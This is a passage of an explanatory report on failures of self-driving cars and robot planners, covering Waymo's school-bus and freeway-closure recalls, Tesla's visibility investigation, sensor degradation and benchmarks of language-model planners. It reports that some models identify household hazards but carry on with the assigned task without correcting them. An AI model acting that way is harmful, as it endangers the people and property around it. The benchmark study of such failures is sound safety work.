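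The engineers found no hardware or software fault, which makes this a functional insufficiency. They also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise did not volunteer information about the dragging to the authorities. It dismissed many of its leaders, cut 24% of its staff, and shut down its public taxi service for an extended period.

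### School buses, 2025–26: cars that stopped and then drove on

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas and many other places, drivers going in both directions on undivided roads must stop and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping for these buses and then driving past them before the signals ended.

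Waymo described one such error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from obstructing "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no trouble with stop arms before 20 August, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the software could classify a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then moved off to get out of the way.

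The car's detection and first decision both worked, since it slowed or stopped. It then made a false prediction about the bus, which triggered a rule that is reasonable in other circumstances, such as when a taxi is blocking a bus at a narrow junction and probably should move. The old rule and the new method could be dangerous in combination even if neither was faulty by itself, and testing either one alone could have missed the problem.

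Waymo's new software reached most of its fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. Its engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had replacement software by 17 November. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 driving systems. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

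Waymo changed its cars' priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on would come before getting out of a vehicle's way. This is a more reliable fix than better prediction would have been, because a car that wrongly concludes it is blocking the bus should still wait. However, it works only if the car recognises the bus and its signals.

Local officials already doubted Waymo's repairs. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) explains that the agency opened its investigation after a media report of a single incident. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 incidents. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. The district counted five incidents after Waymo had assured officials that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo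 to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would.

Testing with real buses did not end the violations either. An article included in testimony to the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour session to which Waymo brought two cars and its host supplied seven school buses from different manufacturers. Another "two or three violations" followed. A parking-lot test can show that a car stops for a bus in that layout, but it leaves out most of the traffic that might cause the software to classify the car as being in the way.

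On 12 January 2026, after the recall repair, a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account based partly on the bus's cameras. The empty car was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out and students were boarding.

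The car's estimate was uncertain, and it acted cautiously until the agent replaced that estimate with a wrong one. The NTSB has not said why the agent gave that answer. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus by then, which may have made it look as though nobody needed to stop. Changing the car's priorities could not have prevented this failure, because the agent's answer removed any reason for the car to wait.

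NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's recall repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The agency opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026. NHTSA says most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the repair. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

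The incidents after the repair mean that either the repair did not fully remove the defect Waymo described or there was another defect. But the fact that most incidents came after the repair does not by itself show that it failed. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair may have included most of a school year. If there were eight incidents a month for two months before the repair and three a month for seven school months after it, 21 of the 37 incidents would fall after the repair, even though it had cut the monthly rate by more than half.

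Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the actual totals are confidential. It also quotes Waymo, which said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had "received no citations since March". This is mildly encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the car and pursue the matter, and most schools close for much of the summer.

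### Freeway closures, 2026: a repair that did not hold

Waymo's cars similarly failed on freeways, were repaired and then failed again. On 11 April 2026 in Phoenix, one drove past a sign announcing a closed ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the cars did not recognise the signs. The filing also describes the construction as planned, so the closures could in principle have been on the cars' maps.

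Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble started near a merge.

It is harder to tell which part of the loop failed in the Bay Area event. Cones on a freeway stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them, so a system that looks only for free space will find some. To rule out those gaps, the system must also recognise that a row of cones means a closed lane. In its filing, Waymo attributes the event to cars failing to recognise roadworks, prioritising the wrong things, or both. If the priorities were at fault, a car might have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway, for instance to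 get away from fast traffic in a merging lane. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars made each error.

Waymo's June recall therefore addressed both. New software for 3,871 driving systems improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them higher among freeway hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, so they did not have to be sure first. Waymo also added better information about planned closures and more ways for remote staff to help. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

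Waymo's cars had trouble with lane closures again that autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Rivers dates this incident to 9 November, but the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November.

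California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Highway 280 with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars deliberately slow everyone behind them. A Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Its software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic, but the published accounts do not explain why the car tried to pass. A human driver would probably have recognized the roadblock from the way the officers were driving.

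California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo told Newsweek that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident and that it had restricted freeway driving elsewhere too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It had offered freeway rides in five of its thirteen operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

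On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One of them, 26E086, concerns the closed lanes and, according to Rivers, covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo has no software fix for the problem yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways, much as it kept them away from likely floods in the spring. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

The other recall concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished a software update for this problem on 6 November. The short public description suggests a problem like the one in Tempe, in which software loses information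 that should still guide it, since an officer's directions still apply when the officer is briefly hidden from view.

The June repair may have helped, since more than three months passed between the return to freeways and the first incident on the November list, though the list may leave out earlier incidents. But the repair clearly did not cover all the closures the cars later met. Closures differ in their signs, cones, vehicles and layout, and a software team can most easily correct for the arrangements that have already caused trouble.

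### What the crash rate of a whole fleet can show

None of these cases shows how often Waymo's cars crash, but the company's own figures are favourable. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026) reported in November that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. When the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*.

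Chance probably doesn't explain an 82% difference over such a distance. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 180. Random variation might move the lower number by about 26 either way, which would still leave a reduction of roughly 80 to 85%.

The choice of comparison matters more, because human crash rates depend on the roads, the time of day and the kind of driver, and many minor crashes never reach the police. Analysts have to adjust for these factors, and different adjustments give different percentages. Waymo produced all three figures and has an interest in the result, which is a reason for outside analysts to repeat the work. Still, the method would have to be very biased to make an increase in crashes look like an 82% reduction.

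A rate for the whole fleet can also hide a specific defect. In the illustration, a new fault that caused ten injury crashes would raise Waymo's total from 180 to 190 and change the reduction from 82% to 81%, which few readers would notice. The school-bus and closed-lane events would have had even less effect, because according to Waymo none of them involved a collision. Cars could keep passing school buses while children were boarding, and the injury rate would not change until someone was hurt.

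Waymo's figures also combine many versions of the software. The version that misjudged school buses was in use for less than three months, and the freeway incidents in the autumn happened after the analysis ended. An average over several years cannot show whether the latest release is better or worse than the previous one.

Even 270 million miles is a short distance for measuring death rates. American drivers have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over that distance if Waymo's roads were typical. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would then have no deaths about one time in twenty.

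Reconstructing a single crash can show engineers what to change, which a percentage cannot do. The Tempe data, for example, revealed a rule that discarded a person's movement history, and the other Volvos that Uber was testing had the same rule. But the reconstruction does not show how many pedestrians the software had handled correctly. Investigators also usually examine a crash only after it has caused harm or a video of it has become popular, so the crashes they study are not a representative sample. The companies control much of this evidence as well. Cruise commissioned the reports on its own crash, and Waymo wrote the descriptions of its defects.

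The most useful measure of how well a car handles a particular hazard is the share of encounters it gets wrong. Rivers' account lists eleven closed-lane events in about six weeks. That is a failure rate of one in a hundred if the cars met 1,100 closures in that time, but one in ten thousand if they met 110,000. The published accounts of the recall do not give the number of closures. A fair comparison would also need the failure rate of human drivers, who make such mistakes too. On that January morning in Austin, five other vehicles passed the bus. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the school-bus recall, but the filing does not include those rates.

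## Can a vehicle tell when it cannot see well enough to drive?

Most of the cars in those incidents had usable sensor data but misinterpreted it. Fog or low sun degrades the data itself, so the car's software also has to detect the loss of quality. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, give the example of heavy rain that cuts a camera's range from 100 metres to 20. If the software misses the change, it may treat the road beyond 20 metres as empty because it detects nothing there.

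A car whose camera can detect obstacles only within 20 metres can still drive safely if its software registers that limit and slows the car. By the earlier stopping formula, at 30 miles per hour it can stop for a broken-down van. If it carries on at 40, it starts braking half a second after detecting the van at 20 metres and hits it at 29 miles per hour.

### What weather does to each sensor

A camera records the light that reaches it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, many times the wavelength of light but much smaller than the 4-millimetre wavelength of a car's radar. Light therefore scatters off the droplets, while radar waves mostly pass through. Raindrops are a millimetre or more across, so heavy rain disturbs radar a little.

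The table below draws partly on *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of the ways in which these sensors fail.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Overexposed areas hide objects | Extra noise | Almost no effect |
| Fog, smoke | Low contrast | Weak echoes, false echoes close to the car | Little effect |
| Dust | Low contrast | Weak echoes, stray points | Little effect |
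| Heavy rain | Blur, drops on the lens | Fewer points, shorter range | Some false echoes at short range |
| Dirt on the sensor | Blind spots | Blind spots, weak echoes | Shorter range |

Lidar does badly in fog because its light has to cross the fog twice. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving, defines visibility as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast. It models the strength P of a lidar echo from distance R as

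P ∝ exp(−2αR)

where α measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. For a visibility of 50 metres, α is about 0.06. A van 32 metres away then keeps about 15% of its contrast in a camera image, but its lidar echo has only about 2% of its clear-air strength. If the fog itself reflects more light than that, the lidar records a point in the fog instead of the van.

Physical tests also show that lidar performs much worse in rain and fog. In experiments cited by the review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, rain of 45 millimetres per hour shortened a lidar's recognition distance by about 30% and removed 45% of its valid points. Fog typically cut the range by a quarter, but when visibility fell to 50 metres, lidar recorded nothing beyond 20 metres. Fog had little effect on radar.

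Simulated tests are weaker evidence for radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) adds artificial rain and fog to the camera and lidar data but leaves the radar data clean, and *FogDrive* does the same with fog. Both reasonably justify this with real measurements in which radar barely changed, but a benchmark with clean radar data cannot show how well radar copes with bad weather.

Artificial rain has its own problems. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes a test in which sensors detected fewer points on a target as the rain got heavier, but then more again at the heaviest setting, 120 millimetres per hour. The nozzle arrangement had changed between settings, which also changed the size and spread of the drops.

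Smith's team, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, therefore tested sensors in real weather. From January 2022 to March 2024, they pointed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. Mist or fog reduced visibility below 1,000 metres for 206 hours, or roughly 1% of the time. On the days they analysed in detail, sensor performance often varied with the rain rate or the visibility. But water on the sensor covers and targets also affected the readings, and the team found it hard to name a level of rain or fog at which a sensor becomes unreliable. A weather report is therefore a poor guide to how far away a particular car can detect a van, so the car needs to work that out from its own data.

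### Noticing the loss

Engineers usually monitor sensors through hardware checks, comparisons between sensors, or signs that a task such as object detection is failing, according to *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026). Signs of a failing task tend to come late, because the system has to start missing objects first. The paper proposes judging the risk from the image itself, by estimating the type and severity of its degradation.

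*VALISENS* (2025) describes a monitor that checks for bad weather, permanent camera faults, and dirt or ice on the lens. In a separate test, an object detector's score fell from 0.65 out of 1 to 0.54 and then 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. A degraded image is therefore a useful sign that the car may be missing objects, but the test did not show how early a monitor would give a warning on a moving car.

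A vehicle can use a second kind of sensor as an independent check on the first. If radar detects solid objects where lidar detects nothing, the lidar has probably lost range. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) describes a system that uses the overlap between the two to make this check and relies more on radar when the lidar degrades.

Cars already on sale respond differently to a degraded sensor. The NHTSA-funded study *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of road grime, blockages and bad repairs. Some driver-assistance functions shut down, some performed worse, and some showed no effect. A function that performs worse but stays on is the most worrying, because the driver may keep relying on it.

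Every such monitor also needs a threshold for warning the driver. Drivers will learn to ignore a monitor that warns whenever the sun is low, but one that warns only when the camera can see almost nothing may do so too late.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it at all times, so it is a driver-assistance system, unlike the driverless taxis discussed so far. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

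NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, in November 2023, a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, according to The Verge (2024). By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

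A last-moment alert is of little use. Suppose a supervising driver needs two seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the car in the earlier example. At 40 miles per hour, the alert has to come when the car is at least 59 metres, or 3.3 seconds, from the van. At 65 miles per hour, the distance is 118 metres. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, neither the driver nor the camera will detect the van that early, so the system has to warn about the fog before the van is visible.

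A driver can notice fog or sun glare without an alert, but can't tell how well the cameras are working in it, especially if the car has driven smoothly through similar glare before. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest some drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

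Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and it would apparently not have changed the other six. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

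On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six more recent incidents. It raised concerns about both the original and the updated software. The agency must complete the analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

On 2 July, NHTSA requested much of the evidence needed to determine how serious the problem is, including the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and the time between a loss of visibility and an alert. It also asked why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss than a red one with a chime.

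NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla's public statements about FSD match the system's design and test results. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to take over when the view ahead disappears.

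Tesla had already given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency now wants the test records and messages behind it. The agency has said only that the document concerns the limits of camera-only sensing. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about this document and the individual crashes. No finding or recall appears to have followed by early December. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths, based on heavily redacted records, but there is no public evidence that poor visibility played a part in them.

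As with the closed-lane incidents, calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require the number of miles driven in such conditions. The investigation has stronger evidence that the software meant to detect poor visibility did not do so in time in the crashes NHTSA examined.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Musk has defended the camera-only design by arguing that sensors can give conflicting readings. If radar detects an obstacle where the camera shows an open road, the software has to choose between them, and Musk argues that this ambiguity adds more risk than the extra sensor removes. He has also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

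The first argument describes a real difficulty. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 100 and report a non-existent one every 1,000 miles, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss only one in 10,000, but it will brake for nothing twice as often as it would with one sensor. A car that brakes only when both agree will almost never brake for nothing, but it will miss about two obstacles in 100, more than it would with one sensor. Older car radars made this choice harder because they measured height poorly and could mistake a bridge for a stopped vehicle. Newer "4D" radars also measure height.

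Software can do better than either rule by weighing the sensors according to how reliable they are at the moment. It may merge the raw data before it looks for objects, or merge the lists of objects that it has found with each sensor. For a single distance, the standard method is

d = (d₁/σ₁² + d₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ their typical errors. Return to the van at 27 metres, which the camera puts at 32. The radar correctly reports 27. If the software assumes a typical error of 1 metre for both, it settles on 29.5 metres, and a car that brakes at the last possible moment hits the van at 13 miles per hour. If it has registered that glare has raised the camera's typical error to 5 metres, it arrives at 27.2 metres and the impact is at less than 4 miles per hour.

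Combining sensors works well only if the system can detect which one has degraded. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* recommends continuously estimating each sensor's condition and passing that estimate to the planner, rather than just marking the sensor as working or broken. This partly answers Musk's objection. Disagreement between camera and radar is awkward, but it is also one of the best signs that something is wrong with one of them. Removing the radar would remove that sign without correcting the camera's error.

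Makers of driverless taxis mostly use several kinds of sensor. Ryan McMichael, who manages sensors at Amazon's driverless taxi company Zoox, considers the mix vital, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Some experiments in smoke support this. Systems that estimated their own movement from lidar alone drifted badly in dense smoke, and *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* reports that adding radar improved the estimates.

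Tesla's main technical answer is its April 2025 claim that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The term appears to mean working from the camera's raw light readings. These may well keep detail that ordinary image processing discards, but they cannot restore light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

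People drive by sight, but in thick fog they can do so safely only by going slowly, and many go too fast. The comparison with human eyes therefore gives only limited support for relying on cameras alone. A camera-only car that accurately measured how far it could see and slowed to match could also be safe, though it would be of limited use in bad weather. Measurements favour radar for detecting objects, at least in fog and smoke. It is harder to say whether cars with radar and lidar have fewer crashes as a result, because nobody has published crash rates for otherwise similar cars with and without them.

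### Smoke that the car drove into

Zoox's driverless taxis carry cameras, radar, lidar and thermal cameras. On 20 June 2026, an empty one drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene in Las Vegas that had no cones around it, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt. Emergency responders then put cones across two of the three lanes.

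In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The recall covered all 105 Zoox vehicles. Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind and had updated the software on 15 July, the day before it filed. It also strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. Like Waymo in the flooding recall, Zoox left the cause field blank.

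Smoke is a reason for caution because it hides what lies behind it and because it is a sign of fire, with hoses and people likely to be in the road. Radar could help with the first problem but might make the second worse, because a radar that measured perfectly through the smoke could show an open lane when the vehicle should still stay out. To stay out, the software has to connect smoke with a fire scene. Zoox's quick software fix, with no new hardware, suggests that the sensors were already picking up enough to recognise the smoke, though the filing does not confirm it.

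The same limit applies to several of the earlier failures. Uber's car in Tempe had radar data on the pedestrian for more than five seconds, and Waymo's car in San Antonio had detected the water. Another sensor would have given each system more evidence of something it had already detected, but the software would have processed that evidence using the same rule for predicting a path or responding to water. Extra sensors reduce errors that differ between sensors but do little about an error in the software that interprets all of them.

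Regulators see the failure to detect smoke as part of a wider problem of self-driving cars interfering with emergency crews. Shortly before the recall, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told developers to stop this interference by the end of July. He described a "clear pattern" of such cases, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), and the failures included not recognising smoke and flares.

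## Do language models that plan for robots know what is physically possible?

Large language models learn many connections from text, such as the one between smoke and a fire scene, which is one reason roboticists use them as planners. Given the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model can infer that a sponge would be useful, even though nobody mentioned one. It may also propose using a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have.

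### From an instruction to a list of steps

The planner typically receives an instruction, a list of actions the robot can perform, a description of the scene and, if it is a VLM, camera images. It then writes steps in a fixed format. A plan for making toast might be to walk to the toaster, switch it on, wait, switch it off, take out the bread and put it on a plate. Unlike a VLA policy, the planner leaves the movements to other software.

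Most actions have preconditions, which are conditions that must hold before a robot can perform the action. For example, a robot can put a cup in a cupboard only if it is holding the cup and the cupboard is open. A traditional planning program searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the robot reaches it. A language model writes a plausible sequence with no built-in check of the preconditions, so it can leave out the step that opens the cupboard.

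In *VESTABENCH*, Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader (2025) tested planners on simulated household tasks, including 100 they wrote themselves. On those 100, when GPT-4.1 Mini had to write the whole plan at once, the simulator could run only 13% of its plans, and the model completed 10% of the tasks. It completed 42% when it chose one step at a time and received the result of each. With feedback from a stronger model and a second attempt, it completed 54%, but only 38% safely.

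The planners also referred to objects that did not exist, or got the locations of real ones wrong. In the toast task, the planner assumed that the bread was on the kitchen table, a reasonable guess in general, even though the scene description listed it as already in the toaster. A robot following the plan would go to the table and find no bread there.

The way researchers test these systems may be part of the problem. *VLN-NF* (2026) notes that standard tests of robots that follow spoken or written directions assume the named object is there and offer no "not found" answer. It adds instructions that name a missing object, such as a plate in a kitchen without one. The robot in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks around before it commits to a plan, and the system then decides whether to proceed, look further or stop. In cooking tasks, it stopped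 when a required object was absent, and it completed more of the tasks that were possible than a similar planner that did not gather evidence first.

Reach and load are harder to put into a list of steps. A robot arm's shoulder motor might support a turning force of 15 newton-metres beyond the arm's own weight. Holding a 3-kilogram pot 30 centimetres from the shoulder takes about 9, but holding it at 80 centimetres takes about 24, which is more than the motor can support. The step is written as "pick up the pot" in both cases. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examines twelve cases in detail. In three of them, the planner went ahead despite a physical or spatial constraint that should have stopped it. In two others, it declared a possible instruction impossible.

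### SayCan: usefulness times feasibility

An early answer came from Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. Their system, SayCan, controlled a robot with one arm and a wheeled base. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short label such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan gives every skill a score:

score = p(useful | instruction) × p(success | current state)

The first factor comes from a language model, which rates how likely each label is as the next step. The second comes from a separate neural network that uses the robot's camera image. This network learned by trial and error, with a reward of 1 when the robot completed a skill and 0 otherwise, so its output approximates the chance of success. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, SayCan adds that skill to the text, and the process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

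Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, three candidate steps might score as follows.

| Candidate step | Usefulness | Feasibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

If the robot chose actions only by how useful they were, it would reach for a sponge that isn't there. The feasibility estimate makes it look for a sponge first, and the language model keeps it from picking up the apple just because the apple is easy to reach.

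Now suppose a yellow packet on the counter looks like a sponge, and the estimated feasibility of "pick up the sponge" rises to 0.80. The skill's score becomes 0.40, and the robot grasps the packet. Any feasibility estimate above 0.54 would have led to the same action. SayCan then adds "pick up the sponge" to the list as if it had worked, and the language model will probably favour "bring it to you" next. The next camera image might reveal the mistake, unless the network still misidentifies the packet as a sponge. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

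In a mock kitchen, the system chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74%. Without the feasibility estimate, it planned 67% correctly. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, where removing the estimate cut correct plans from 64% to 18%. Wrong feasibility estimates caused 35% of the full system's errors, and the language model caused the rest, often by stopping too early on long tasks.

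SayCan's score has no term for harm. If a robot had learned to pour water reliably, pouring it over a plugged-in toaster could receive a high feasibility estimate, and only a low usefulness rating from the language model would then keep the robot from choosing that action.

### Harmful orders and ordinary tasks

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on 942 household scenarios described in text. Its framework, SAFEL, separates openly harmful orders from ordinary tasks with a hidden hazard. For example, a planner should refuse to cut a cable holding up a television, but if asked to toast a sandwich in flammable wrapping, it should remove the wrapping first and then toast it. A program checks the plans for ordinary tasks step by step.

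GPT-4o refused 97.2% of the harmful orders but produced a safe, working plan for only 41.75% of the ordinary tasks. The best planner, OpenAI's o1, managed this for 44.75%. Refusing seems to need much less physical understanding than planning. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, refused 99.1% of the harmful orders and accepted all the ordinary tasks, but none of its plans worked.

More than half of GPT-4o's failed plans left out a necessary step. Almost a quarter of the failures were "grammar" errors, such as naming an action that the program did not define. A robot would probably reject such a plan, so it poses little danger. Excluding those cases, GPT-4o's rate of safe plans would be about 48%.

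Other tests found far lower refusal rates. *SafeMind* (2025) pairs instructions with AI-generated images in 5,558 samples and uses GPT-4 to judge the responses. Each of the seven models safely handled fewer than 12% of the harmful instructions, such as "pour hot water near the dog", and GPT-4o safely handled 10.3%. In VestaBench, the planners avoided only one or two of 30 unsafe instructions, although their prompt told them to answer "Avoid" in such cases.

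One explanation for the difference is the form of the question. Son and colleagues asked the models to accept or refuse, while the other two tests asked for a plan and left the models to recognise while planning that they should refuse. Another is that many of the instructions in VestaBench are foolish rather than malicious, such as heating minced meat in a toaster, and a model trained to refuse violent requests may have had little training on those.

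SafeMind also includes ordinary instructions that the scene makes dangerous, such as switching on a microwave with a cat inside. GPT-4o responded safely to 19.1% of these. When the instruction itself stated the safety rule, for example that the oil must go into the pan within two steps of switching on the stove, GPT-4o followed it in 89.7% of cases. The models could therefore follow most stated safety rules, but often failed to work out the rule themselves.

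The same paper proposes a planner that looks up safety rules in a database and checks its output at several stages. Built on GPT-4o, the planner raised the average safety rate to 71.9%, compared with 47.4% for the best existing design. The researchers derived the rules from 300 of the benchmark's tasks and tested the planner on the rest, so it would probably improve safety less for a robot in an unfamiliar home.

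### Recognising a hazard and doing something about it

Suppose a robot has to wash a butter knife and there is a phone in the sink. A VLM shown a picture of the sink may correctly identify that the phone is at risk, but still include turning on the tap when it plans the robot's actions.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six kinds of kitchen hazard in two settings. In one, the model only had to identify the hazard. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot doing a household task and had to remove the hazard before continuing. Given an image and a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards but took the right corrective action for only 60.1%. With the image alone, the figures were 52.5% and 33.1%.

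Its results varied greatly by hazard. With the text description, it dealt with every fire hazard, but for falls and trips it identified the hazard in 13 of 17 scenes (76.5%) and corrected it in 2 (11.8%). The sample was this small because the researchers ran this expensive model on only 100 examples. The smaller models, which they tested more fully, showed the same pattern. Qwen 3 VL 32B identified 57.2% of the hazards and corrected 19.7%.

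Qwen chose the expected action in 80.7% of steps without a hazard, so its problem was not a general inability to plan. Most of the wrong actions across the models would have advanced the household task, which suggests that pursuing the assigned goal kept the models from dealing with the hazard. The robot passed only if it responded to the hazard at once with the one action the researchers counted as correct, so a plan to move the phone two steps later would have failed even if the tap was still off.

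Some hazards appear only after the robot has started. In one scenario from Lu, Chen and colleagues' *IS-Bench* (2025), a robot has to put an apple on a plate, but when it opens the cupboard it finds that the plate is stained. The benchmark has 161 simulated scenarios containing 388 risks, and it checks safety during the task as well as at the end. A robot that puts the apple on the dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the plate ends up clean.

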